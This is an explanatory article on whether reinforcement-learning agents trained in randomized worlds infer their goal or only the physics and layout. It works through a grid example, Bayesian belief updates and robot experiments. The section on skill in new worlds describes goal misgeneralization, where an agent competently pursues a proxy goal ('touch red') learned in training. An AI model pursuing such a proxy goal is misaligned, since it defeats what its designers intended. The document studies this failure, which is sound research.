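# Do adaptive agents infer their goal, or only the physics and the map? How experiments tell the difference

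## What is the difference between inferring a goal, inferring physics and inferring a map?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to act from numerical rewards. At every time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a reward. An episode is one run of this loop from a starting position to an end. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In current systems a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward per episode.

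The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of possible states, a set of possible actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function, often written P, gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. It contains the physics of the world, such as friction, wind or the effect of a broken joint, and is usually called the "dynamics". The reward function, R, scores the agent's behaviour. It is also called the "goal", so an agent has the right goal when it pursues what R rewards.

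An agent trained in a single world tends to fail in a slightly different one, so researchers train agents in many different worlds. In domain randomization, the simulator sets features of the world at random. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives masses, friction, motor delays, colours and camera positions as typical examples. The simulator usually draws these values once, at the start of each episode, and training maximizes the reward averaged over all the draws.

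A contextual Markov decision process describes a family of worlds as one problem. Each world has a context, which can be a level number, a random seed or a list of physical parameters. The simulator picks a context at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The context determines the dynamics, the reward function, the starting state and how much of the state the agent observes, but not the set of actions. If the agent sees the whole context, it can treat it as part of the state, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. If part of the context is hidden, the agent has to infer that part and keep track of its own uncertainty, as *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) points out in defining the problem.

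This definition allows the reward function to change with the context, but in practice the reward often stays the same. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues counted as built for, or adaptable to, tests of generalization, 42 varied the starting state, which includes the layout of a level, 20 varied the reward and 19 varied the dynamics. None varied the reward alone. When engineers train a robot in simulation for use in reality, the reward function is normally the same in both. Research on hidden physics commonly keeps the reward fixed by design. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) follows four earlier papers in varying only the dynamics across contexts. An agent can therefore have adapted to many new environments without its goal ever changing.

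### What is in view and what the agent has to find out

The layout, also called the map, is the arrangement of walls, objects and starting places in one episode. Strictly, a wall belongs to the dynamics, since it changes what happens when the agent steps towards it, but in practice it differs because the agent can usually see it. A camera image or a top-down view shows the walls before the agent has moved, so the agent can find a route by planning. A designer can change the observations so that the layout is no longer visible. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces ColorGrid, a test world where the agent moves over a square of cells but receives cell labels that are scrambled differently for each task. Crossing to a neighbouring cell makes the reported position jump to an unrelated place, so the agent has to infer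 the map by moving about and remembering where each move led.

Wind and friction are seldom visible in an image, but an agent can infer them by comparing what it commanded with what happened. The reward function is also seldom visible, but the agent gets evidence about it only when it does something the function scores, or when some other signal reveals the goal.

Wind, another task that Grigsby and colleagues use, hides both the physics and the goal in their simplest form. A point moves on a plane according to s′ = s + a + w, where s is its position, a is the commanded move and w is a wind that stays constant throughout the task. The agent knows s and a and sees s′, so it can calculate the wind exactly from a single step, as w = s′ − s − a. Finding the target takes longer, and the agent needs different evidence and different behaviour to collect it. Outside a small disk around the target,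 the reward is e^(−d), where d is the distance to the target's centre. One such reward gives the agent the distance but not the direction, so it needs rewards from three points that do not lie on a line to locate the target.

An older version of the same task, in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021), hides only the wind. The target is unmarked but always in the same place, so training can store its position in the weights, leaving the agent nothing to infer about it at test time. In the same paper's Semi-Circle task, the movement rule never changes and only the target's position is hidden. A good score on the older Wind task therefore shows that an agent can infer physics, but not whether it can infer a goal.

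### A grid with a red and a blue block

A small example is enough to show the difference. The agent lives on a walled grid that holds one red and one blue block. Touching the rewarded block gives a reward of 1, and touching the other gives 0. After either touch, both blocks vanish and a new pair appears in new places, for ten rounds an episode. The agent sees the grid from above and receives its latest reward as an input. The walls differ between episodes, and an invisible wind may push the agent after each move. Some versions of the grid have a lamp that lights up in the rewarded colour. *DynaMITE-RL* (2024) provides a precedent for the core of this example, using a five-by-five grid with two possible goals, one worth 1 and the other 0.

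A goal cue is anything the agent observes that carries information about which reward function applies. The lamp is a goal cue, and so is the reward from a touch. Accidental regularities also count. If touching blue happened to be rewarded in every training episode with wind blowing east, being blown east would be as good a cue as the lamp.

Suppose there are five equally likely conditions, still air or a wind from one of four sides, and that a wind pushes the agent one extra cell after half of its moves. Suppose also that each colour is equally likely to be rewarded. In one episode, the wind pushes east, blue is rewarded, and there is no lamp. The agent's opening view shows the walls and the two blocks, but not the wind or which colour is rewarded.

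The agent steps north on open floor and lands one cell north. This is certain in still air and happens half the time in any wind, so the probability of still air rises from 1/5 to 1/3, and that of each wind falls to 1/6. The agent steps north again and lands one cell north and one cell east. Only an eastward wind can cause that, so its probability rises to 1. If the agent had taken its first step along the eastern wall, the wall would have blocked any push to the east, and an ordinary step north would have left still air and an eastward wind equally likely, at 2/7 each.

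Then the agent touches the red block and receives 0. One of the two blocks gives a reward, so it must be the blue one. If the agent remembers this, it can collect 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds.

| What the agent observes | Wind | Walls | Paying colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening view | Nothing | Complete | Nothing |
| A step on open floor with no drift | Still air more likely | Nothing new | Nothing |
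| A step that ends one cell too far east | East wind, for certain | Nothing new | Nothing |
| A step along the east wall with no drift | Still air and east wind remain equally likely | Nothing new | Nothing |
| Touching red, reward 0 | Nothing | Nothing new | Blue, for certain |
| The lamp lights up blue | Nothing | Nothing | Blue, if the lamp is reliable |

The proviso about memory matters more for the colour than for the wind. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) studied a very similar grid, in which an agent starts in a corner and makes random moves in a hidden wind. They calculated how much knowing the wind improves the best possible prediction of the next step. Averaged over the whole interior of the grid, with all winds equally likely, the gain was 0.871 on their scale, but at the places the agent actually visited it was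 only 0.077. After fifty steps the wind has usually blown the agent to the downwind side, so even a policy with no memory can infer the wind from the agent's position. When they removed this clue by moving the agent to a random cell every two steps, the gain rose to 0.723. Touching a block leaves no such clue, because the new pair of blocks looks the same whatever reward the old pair gave. Without a lamp, the result of the touch exists only in the agent's memory.

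### Adapting from memory with fixed weights

The agent's weights stay fixed throughout this episode, so the change in its behaviour between round one and round two comes from its memory of recent events. This is called in-context adaptation, whereas in training an optimizer updates the weights. Run and Ding (2026) make the same distinction in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* and add a behavioural test. The agent receives the same observation after two different histories, and it passes if its choice shifts in the direction the histories justify. An agent with memory can still fail, because a network can learn to ignore its memory.

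What an ideal agent would keep in memory is a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden facts of the episode that it updates as evidence comes in. The fractions above are such a belief. For a wind w and a paying colour g, with no lamp, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_t(w,g)\;\propto\;p(w,g)\,\prod_{i=1}^{t}P_w(o_{i+1}\mid o_i,a_i)\;R_g(r_i\mid o_i,a_i)$$

Here p(w,g) is how often the pair occurs in training, P_w is the probability of the next observation under that wind, R_g is the probability of the reward under that rewarded colour, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the simulator draws the wind and the colour independently, p(w,g) is a product of two terms, so the whole expression splits into two factors. One depends only on the wind and the observed movements, and the other only on the colour and the observed rewards. An agent could therefore compute the wind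 factor perfectly without computing the colour factor at all.

*VariBAD* (2019) treats both the reward function and the dynamics as unknown and compresses what experience reveals about them into a short learned code. In *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (2019), Humplik, Galashov and colleagues train one part of the system to estimate a belief about the task and give that estimate to the policy as an extra observation. Many other agents have no explicit belief. A network with memory, trained only to earn reward, may come to behave as if it had one, and experiments are needed to find out whether that implicit belief covers the goal.

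### Fixed-goal, goal-told and goal-inferring agents

A fixed-goal agent pursues the same goal whatever the evidence about the reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, in some cases followed by a second stage with another object, and gave them a new maze in every episode. They then put the agents into mazes with two objects, often ones the agents had never seen. Although the mazes were new each time, the agents showed stable preferences, which came from training. A single score for each object predicted the favourite in about 90% of the pairings that Brown and Young had left out when fitting the scores.

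A goal-told agent receives the current goal as an input and acts on it. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose destination changes with every journey and is included in its observations. They also note that when rewards vary, a policy often needs some indication of the goal, because otherwise no single policy could do well in every context. In the grid, an agent that goes to whichever colour the lamp shows is goal-told. It may be extremely flexible, but its flexibility depends entirely on the lamp.

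A goal-inferring agent works out its current goal from evidence, such as, in the simplest case, which touches have earned a reward. The difference between these agents and agents that are told their goal is a matter of degree, because reading a lamp that signals the goal also uses evidence. One network may follow the lamp when it is lit and rely on past rewards when it is off.

An unannounced change in which block gives reward separates the goal-inferring agent from the fixed-goal and goal-told agents. Suppose touching the red block earns one point per round for five rounds, then touching the blue block does so for the next five, while a lamp stays red throughout. A fixed-goal agent trained on red scores 5 in the first half and 0 in the second. The goal-told agent scores the same, because its input, the lamp, never changes. The goal-inferring agent has to guess in round one, so it scores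 4.5 on average in the first half. In round six it touches red, gets nothing and switches to blue, which earns it 4 more points and brings its total to 8.5. An oracle baseline, a comparison agent that is given the hidden fact the tested agent must infer, would score 10.

The figure of 8.5 is based on the assumption that the agent takes an unexpected 0 as a sign of change. If the rewarded colour never changed within a training episode, the agent had good reason to treat one touch as conclusive, and we can't predict how it would respond to a contradictory result. Run and Ding point out more generally that success on new tasks does not show that an agent can handle a task that changes partway through.

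### Skill in new worlds and the right goal in them

In the first five rounds of that test, the fixed-goal agent did slightly better than the agent that infers its goal. If red had also been rewarded in every training episode, the fixed-goal agent would look thoroughly adaptive. It would find its way through walls it had never seen, correct for an unfamiliar wind, and get faster over the ten rounds as its belief about the wind became more precise. An observer could easily conclude that the agent works out its goal in each new world. Improvement within an episode is weak evidence for this, even when the rewards are visible. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* that language-model agents improved almost as much when the experimenters flipped, randomized or removed the rewards.

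In this case, "touch red" would be a proxy goal, one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but not in some other situations. The designer wanted the agent to touch whichever block gives reward, and no training episode distinguished the two goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a distinction Langosco and colleagues proposed in 2022 between losing the ability to reach targets in a new situation and aiming for the wrong targets there. The second failure is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with an agent that ignored a moved coin and ran to where the coin used to be.

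Adapting better to physics and maps does not prevent this failure and can make the result worse. In an episode where blue is rewarded, an agent that bumps into blocks at random scores about 5 out of 10. The red-seeking agent corrects for the wind, takes the shortest route around the walls, touches red ten times and scores 0.

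## When does training make it worthwhile to infer the goal?

Training can stop an agent from always touching red only if blue is rewarded in some episodes and checking the reward increases the agent's return enough in those episodes to matter. Both conditions depend on the agent's initial belief, which is what it can take for granted when an episode starts.

### A joint belief over physics and goal

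Let θ stand for the hidden physics of an episode and φ for its hidden goal, which in the grid are the wind and the paying colour. The agent can update its joint belief b_t(θ, φ) one step at a time. If it takes action a_t in state s_t, receives reward r_t and arrives in state s_{t+1}, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into the new one:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta,\phi)=\frac{b_t(\theta,\phi)\,P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_\phi(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{\theta',\phi'}b_t(\theta',\phi')\,P_{\theta'}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,R_{\phi'}(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

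Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) write the update this way in *RL for Latent MDPs*, except that they use a single index for a world's physics and reward together. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) keeps the two separate and updates the belief in two steps. The agent revises its belief using the next state, predicts the reward from the revised belief, and then revises the belief again using the reward it receives.

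In the grid, the belief covers ten combinations of wind and rewarded colour, each starting at probability 1/10. After the agent steps north without drifting and touches red for a reward of 0, still air with blue rewarded has probability 1/3, and each wind with blue rewarded has probability 1/6. The step alone had already produced these wind probabilities, so the reward identified the colour without changing them.

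The separation holds only because the simulator draws wind and colour independently, as You and Kurniawati also assume. If blue gave the reward in every training episode with an east wind and red gave it in all the others, an agent that took enough steps to be sure of the wind could score 10 in every episode without ever using a reward as evidence of which colour was correct.

Humplik and colleagues show that, when the agent can see the rest of the state, the best policy depends only on that state and the current belief about the task. If red was rewarded in every training episode, the initial belief assigns probability 1 to φ = red and 0 to φ = blue. Updates only multiply and rescale these probabilities, so the 0 stays at 0. The goal part of the belief is therefore constant, and the best policy in training depends only on the state and the belief about the physics. Using a lamp, a remembered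 reward or any other cue to the goal cannot raise the training score.

A trained agent might still respond to goal cues. The policy "touch red, but switch to blue after a failure" also scores 10 in all these episodes, because touching red never fails. Training on reward alone therefore can't distinguish it from "always touch red". Bayes' rule also doesn't determine what the agent should do if touching red returned 0, because every combination the agent still considers possible gives that event zero probability, making the update 0/0. The network's architecture, initial weights and training algorithm determine which of the tied policies it learns.

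The same problem occurs in meta-learning, where a system trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. According to *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019), most such methods need training tasks that are mutually exclusive, meaning that no single model can solve all of them. Otherwise the system can ignore the examples. Similarly, the single rule "touch red" solves every episode in which touching red is rewarded, however much the walls and the wind differ.

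### Why memory pays when the physics varies

For the same reason, inferring the wind would be pointless if the wind never changed. Domain randomization varies the physics by design. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) model the simulator as a latent Markov decision process, which is a contextual Markov decision process whose context the agent never sees.

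In a single known world, the best policy can ignore the past, because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. In a latent Markov decision process, earlier events give evidence about which world the agent is in, so the best policy generally depends on the past.

Chen and colleagues define the loss from not knowing the world as the gap between the best possible return in the real world and the return of the policy learned in simulation. They assume that the real world is one of the simulated ones and that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. For the best policy with memory, the loss grows roughly with the square root of H, the number of steps in the episode, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long episodes. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to H in the worst case. If every two worlds differ clearly in at least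 one place, the loss of the policy with memory grows only with a power of log H. The proof constructs a policy that first visits the places where the worlds differ, rules out worlds until one is left, and then follows the best policy for it.

These simulated worlds all share one reward function. Chen and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to varying rewards, and Kwon, Efroni and colleagues let both rewards and physics vary from the start. The theory applies equally to goals and physics, and remembering evidence about either is useful only if it varies. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues also note that with M equally likely worlds, the best policy without memory earns at least 1/M of what the best policy with memory earns. In a windless grid with two equally likely rewarded colours, M is 2. Always touching red averages 5 points and the best policy with memory averages 9.5, so the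 policy without memory gets 53% as much, close to the guaranteed minimum of 50%.

*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a very small example in which only the physics varies. A number x changes by the rule x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t, where u is the controller's push and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. The goal in both worlds is to keep x near zero without pushing hard. A linear controller without memory pushes u_t = k·x_t, which brings x back to zero only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. That means k must be between −2.1 and −0.1 if a is 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 if a is −1.1, so no k works for both. The controller u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}, which remembers one step, stabilizes both. Once the motion has settled, the size of x falls to about 0.85 of its previous value at each step, and x also changes sign at every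 step if a is negative. The remembered value therefore has the same sign as the current one if a is 1.1, where the formula works like k ≈ −0.25, and the opposite sign if a is −1.1, where it works like k ≈ +0.25.

This controller adapts to the dynamics by storing a single number, but it clearly does not infer its goal. In the grid, remembering the wind can help in a similar way. Suppose two routes to the red block are equally short, and one passes directly west of the blue block. If the wind pushes east, an agent on that route has a one-in-two chance of landing on blue, which ends the round. An agent that remembers an earlier push to the east takes the other route.

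In robot experiments, memory often helps when the physics is randomized, but not always. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) gave its policies the goal as an input, so only the physics was hidden. A memoryless policy trained with randomization could not do the task consistently, while policies with a recurrent memory or the last eight states and actions did better. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), a robot hand rotated an object, and the policy with memory achieved the highest median number of successful rotations in a row, 13. But in *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023), a memoryless policy did best in every experiment on the real robot. The paper's explanation is that training had randomized the physics only over a narrow range, so memory could add little.

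### What switching colours earns

Suppose red pays in a fraction p of training episodes, with p at least one half, and blue pays in the rest. There is no lamp, and an episode has N rounds. An agent that always touches red earns N points when red pays and 0 when blue pays, which averages pN. An agent that starts with red and switches after a failure earns N when red pays and N − 1 when blue pays, because it loses only the first round. Its average is

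$$pN+(1-p)(N-1)=N-(1-p)$$

and the gain from using the reward as evidence is

$$N-(1-p)-pN=(1-p)(N-1)$$

For ten rounds, the numbers are as follows.

| Share of episodes in which red pays | Always red | Switch after a failure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.99 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

At p = 0.5, an agent that ignores the reward loses almost half of the achievable score, and any reasonable training run should find the better policy. A robot in *VLRLA* (2026) faced a similar choice between two plates, with only the reward to show which was the target, and its success rate rose once it had received feedback. At p = 0.99, the two agents' scores differ in only one episode out of a hundred, where the red-seeking agent scores 0 and the switching agent scores 9. Longer episodes don't change this much, because the gain as a share of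 the maximum score is (1 − p)(N − 1)/N, which never exceeds 1 − p.

Real training rarely reaches the exact optimum. For general latent Markov decision processes, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately best policy can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of worlds. The grid is far easier than their worst case, but a learner that has settled on red seldom touches blue, so even when blue is the goal, it seldom gets the reward that would teach it to switch.

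*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) models imperfect training by assuming that it may return any policy whose average return is within a small threshold ε of the best. If the grid's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, always touching red falls short of the best by 0.009 at p = 0.99. With ε = 0.01, training may therefore stop at the red-seeking policy. This holds as long as blue is the rewarded color in no more than about one episode in 90. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for cases where episodes that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one are rare. More training can shrink ε and so in principle recover the shortfall, but at p = 1 there is no shortfall to recover.

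A small gain also has to outweigh a network's tendency towards simpler solutions. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this tendency in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In one setting, the network had to predict the next ball drawn from an urn based on earlier draws, and the training data came from a fixed number of urns. The network behaved as if only those urns existed when there were few of them, and as if any urn were possible when there were many. At intermediate numbers, it often began by treating any urn as possible, then switched to behaving as if only the training urns existed. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted these changes almost perfectly with a model that weighs how well each strategy fits the data against how complex it is.

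Their networks predicted sequences and did not act for reward, so the comparison with the grid is an analogy. Still, "switch after a failure" requires the network to store a reward and use it later, which "always red" does not, and a gain of 0.09 points in 10 may not be enough for training to produce a mechanism for this. If training includes only one urn, a network that predicts as if no other urns exist would make the same prediction after any sequence of balls, just as a belief with all its weight on red never changes.

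Varying the reward does not guarantee that past rewards become useful. If each colour is rewarded in half of the episodes and a lamp shows the right colour in a fraction q of them, an agent that always follows the lamp earns qN. An agent that follows the lamp but switches after a failure earns N − (1 − q). The gain from attending to rewards is therefore (1 − q)(N − 1), the same formula with q in place of p. With a lamp that is right 99% of the time, the gain over ten rounds is 0.09 points. Such training could produce a goal-told agent that ignores a failed touch.

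### How much randomized physics leaves to infer

A designer can randomize the physics and still leave little to work out from past events. In the grid that Smirnov and colleagues studied, the agent's position gave the wind away, and in other worlds the hidden setting may hardly change what happens next. Their measure of what is left, which they call predictive headroom, compares two predictors of the next state. Both see the current state and action, and only one also knows θ. The headroom is the difference between their lowest achievable average log losses, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. This difference equals the mutual information between θ and the next state, given the current state and action:

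$$I(\theta;s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,\bar P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here P̄ is the prediction made without θ. It averages P_θ over all possible worlds, weighting each world by its probability given that state and action. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected extra log loss from using P̄ when P_θ is correct. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.693 nats of information.

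They tested three worlds, with 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting. Wind is the grid already described, where the chance of a push along each axis differs between episodes. In Resistance, the agent's actions fail with a hidden probability of up to 0.9, and a failed action changes nothing. In Attractor, a point mass whose position and velocity are visible is pulled towards one of four corners, and the agent does not know which.

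They calculated three figures for each world. The fixed reference averages over a set of states and actions that does not depend on what the agent did, and it weights each hidden setting as at the start of the episode. The matched figure keeps those weights but uses only the states and actions that occurred. The visited figure, which is the headroom, also accounts for what each state reveals about the hidden setting.

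| World | Fixed reference | Matched | Visited (headroom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

All three worlds end up with little headroom, for different reasons. In Wind, the agent spends much of its time where walls block the drift, which lowers the figure by 29%. The evidence in the agent's position then removes 88% of the rest. In Attractor, the two reference figures are the same because the pull's effect on the point's motion carries the same amount of information everywhere away from the boundaries. Almost all the loss comes from the point's position and velocity, which show where the pull has been taking it. In Resistance, the state reveals little, but headroom is small from the start because knowing the failure rate makes the success or failure of a single action only slightly easier to predict.

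Resets confirm that the evidence builds up in the state. In Wind, moving the agent to a random cell and direction every ten steps raised the headroom from 0.078 to 0.411, and doing so every two steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting the point to a random position and zero velocity every ten steps raised the headroom from 0.112 to 0.473. Resetting only the position raised it to just 0.143, because the point kept its velocity, which carried evidence about the corner. The resets also changed which states the agent visited, so Smirnov and colleagues do not attribute the whole increase to lost evidence.

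Randomizing the physics may therefore leave nothing worth inferring from memory, and widening the range of parameters does not reliably fix this. In Wind and Attractor, the fixed reference and the headroom stayed far apart as the disturbance grew stronger. Smirnov and colleagues did not train policies or compare returns. A trained agent would visit different states than a random one, so its headroom could be higher or lower.

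Headroom measures prediction, but better predictions may not increase reward. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo et al., 2025) proposes a test based on returns. It calls an environment memory-improvable if agents that receive more information about the state score higher than agents that receive less, with everything else roughly equal. In its version of the game Battleship, one agent sees only whether its last shot hit, and another sees a record of all its hits and misses. The difference in their scores is the reward that a good memory could add. The 4.5 points in the grid at p = 0.5 are a gain of this kind.

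Scores can also be misleading. In most of the simulated robot tasks that Tao and colleagues examined with positions or velocities hidden, memoryless agents given full information did worse than recurrent agents given only partial information. Something other than missing information, such as the type of network, must have held the memoryless agents back. Headroom avoids this problem because it depends only on the worlds and the data.

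### The same measure for the reward

Smirnov and colleagues hold the reward fixed in all their worlds, so their study contains no equivalent for goals. A natural extension, which is not theirs, replaces the next state with the reward and the physics with the goal:

$$I(\phi;r\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(R_\phi(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,\bar R(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

R̄ is the best prediction of the reward from the current state and action alone. The quantity measures how much knowing the goal would improve a prediction of the next reward.

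The published measure closest to I(φ; r | s, a) comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They study systems that learn from recorded experience to compress a task into a short code, and they want that code to share as much information as possible with the task's identity. Up to a constant, a lower bound on this shared information is the information that the code shares with the next state and reward, given the state and action. The bound combines physics and goal and serves as a training objective, whereas I(φ; r | s, a) would describe a training environment. Li and colleagues condition on the state and action to address a problem that also matters here. When the recordings for different tasks come from agents that behave differently, a system can learn to recognize a task by where the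 recorded agent went and ignore the rewards.

In the grid, the state here consists of the visible walls, blocks and agent, without the last reward or a lamp. A step that touches no block gives no reward under either goal, so only touches contribute to the measure. If the agent touches blocks at random and each colour is rewarded half the time (p = 0.5), the measure is 0.693 nats per touch, its maximum. If one colour is rewarded 99% of the time (p = 0.99), it falls to 0.056, or 8% of the maximum. The gain in score falls further, to 2% of its value at p = 0.5.

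The measure also depends on who collects the data, as it does for wind. If the agent that starts with red and switches after a failure plays equal numbers of red-paying and blue-paying episodes, then out of every 20 touches, ten are of red and pay, one is of red and fails, and nine are of blue and pay. A touch of blue always pays in this data and a touch of red almost always does, so the figure drops to 0.168 nats. The agent's choices reveal which colour pays, much as its position reveals the wind. With a reliable lamp in view, the figure is 0 because the state already shows which colour pays.

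An environment with a fixed goal also scores 0, but the matched figure distinguishes the two cases. It weights each goal by its frequency at the start of the episode, regardless of what the state reveals, so it is 0.693 for the grid with the lamp and 0 for the grid where red is always rewarded. Removing the lamp from the first grid hides the rewarded colour again. In the second, neither resets nor a different way of collecting data can raise the figure, so the designer has to vary the reward itself.

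## What do agents trained under randomized physics learn to infer?

Agents trained under randomized physics provide some of the best evidence that a network can adapt using memory, without changing its weights. Robots have kept walking with a locked knee, and a game-playing agent has worked out rules it was never told. Whether any of them also inferred a goal depends on what varied between training episodes, what the agent received as input, and what it could learn only from what happened as it acted.

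### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI trained a neural network in simulation to control a humanoid robot hand, then ran it on a real one. A separate solver program computed the moves, and the network carried them out one at a time. Each move was either a flip, which brings a different face to the top, or a 90-degree rotation of the top face.

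The network's input included the orientation and face angles that the cube should have after the current move. During training, the simulator set a new random target after every success, up to 50 times per episode. The reward was for bringing the cube closer to the target, with 5 extra points for reaching it and a 20-point penalty for dropping the cube. The hand was a goal-told agent, because the network did not receive the reward as an input and could learn its goal only from the target it was given. When the hand turned the wrong face by accident, it usually turned the face back and went on to the original target.

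Akkaya and colleagues trained a neural network to manipulate a cube with a robot hand, without giving it any information about the physics. Training began in one simulated world, set up to match measurements of the real robot, and the range of each physical setting widened whenever the hand did well at the edge of the current range. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. The network had a recurrent memory, and the researchers expected it to learn to adjust to each new world, which they call meta-learning. Because they trained each policy on only one task, they define the term narrowly, as "learning about the dynamics of the underlying Markov decision process".

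To test for this, they ran 10,000 simulated trials consisting only of flips. They disturbed the hand after its 10th flip and again after its 30th, and let it continue to the 50th. For each flip, they recorded the average time and how often the hand failed. The average times include only trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest worlds would have dropped out of the average as the hand failed, and even a hand that learned nothing would have seemed to speed up.

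Without any disturbance, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds. Failures were most common in the first few flips.

- **Wiping the memory.** The physics stayed the same, but the next flip was slower, and then the hand sped up again. It was still faster than on its very first flip, and failures stayed close to zero. Akkaya and colleagues point out that by then the cube lay well in the hand, whereas each trial starts with the cube in a random position.
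- **Redrawing the physics.** The memory, the position of the cube and the current goal all stayed the same. Flips slowed down and then sped up again, but the hand failed more often than after a memory wipe, probably because it kept making movements that suited the old physics.
- **Locking a random joint.** Failures jumped and then gradually declined. The hand never quite caught up with hands that had a locked joint from the start. Its memory may have committed too firmly to the earlier physics, or it may simply have had less time to learn about the fault.

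Some of the 1.6 seconds saved after the first flip must come from the better position of the cube, so the slowdown after a memory wipe is clearer evidence that the network infers physics. Even that slowdown may not be entirely due to lost information about physics, because the network's inputs contain positions but no velocities. A wipe therefore also erases what the memory held about current movement, although a few new readings should restore that.

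Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the cube's properties from the memory of the hand's controller. Within seconds, this network could tell whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy, but its accuracy for the cube's mass was only 50–60%.

We can't tell from these results whether an agent would use its rewards to infer its goal, as the same experiment on the grid shows. Suppose an episode lasts 50 rounds, a lamp always shows the rewarded colour, the wind changes after rounds 10 and 30, and the blocks are far enough apart that the wind never pushes the agent onto the wrong one. One agent follows the lamp and ignores its rewards. Another follows the lamp but would switch colours after a failed touch. Both go off course when the wind changes, and both recover once they have learned the new wind. The second agent never has a failed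 touch, so the two produce the same record in all 50 rounds.

### What a walking robot stores in memory

In *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion*, Siekmann, Valluri and colleagues (2020) trained networks to control Cassie, a two-legged robot. The networks received a desired forward speed, a clock signal and estimates of the robot's posture and movement. The reward formula, which never changed, scored how closely the robot matched a reference walk and whether it kept going straight. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for 61 physical parameters, including the mass and damping of the joints. It varied the pelvis's centre of mass most aggressively, over a 31 cm range from front to back.

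On the real robot, all ten recurrent networks trained with this randomization walked until the 40-second cutoff. Only two of the ten trained without it did, and that group averaged 11.7 seconds. Memoryless networks trained with randomization shook so badly that Siekmann and colleagues did not risk running them on the robot.

To check what the recurrent walking networks had stored, they trained a second network, a decoder, to estimate the true physical parameters from a walking network's memory. They trained the decoder on 40,000 examples and tested it on 10,000. Its average error for the front-to-back position of the pelvis's centre of mass was 1.77 mm if the walking network had trained with randomization and 2.99 mm if it had not. For most of the other parameters, randomization gave no advantage.

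Siekmann and colleagues suggest that joint mass and damping mattered too little to be worth tracking, so the networks learned a walk that tolerated any value. The centre of mass varied too widely for one walk to do the same. Similarly, in the grid, an agent that always stays well clear of the blue block on its way to the red one can manage without knowing the wind. A parameter can therefore vary in every episode without being worth inferring, much as a world's physics can vary and still leave little predictive headroom.

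The decoder could roughly estimate the physics even for networks that had never trained with varied physics. A memory that summarizes recent movement contains traces of whatever influenced that movement. Decoding a fact from an agent's memory therefore doesn't show that the agent uses it, and comparing the decoder's errors for the two kinds of training gives better evidence than either error alone. Tests that try to decode a goal from an agent's memory would need a similar comparison.

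### The Adaptive Agent and its hidden rules

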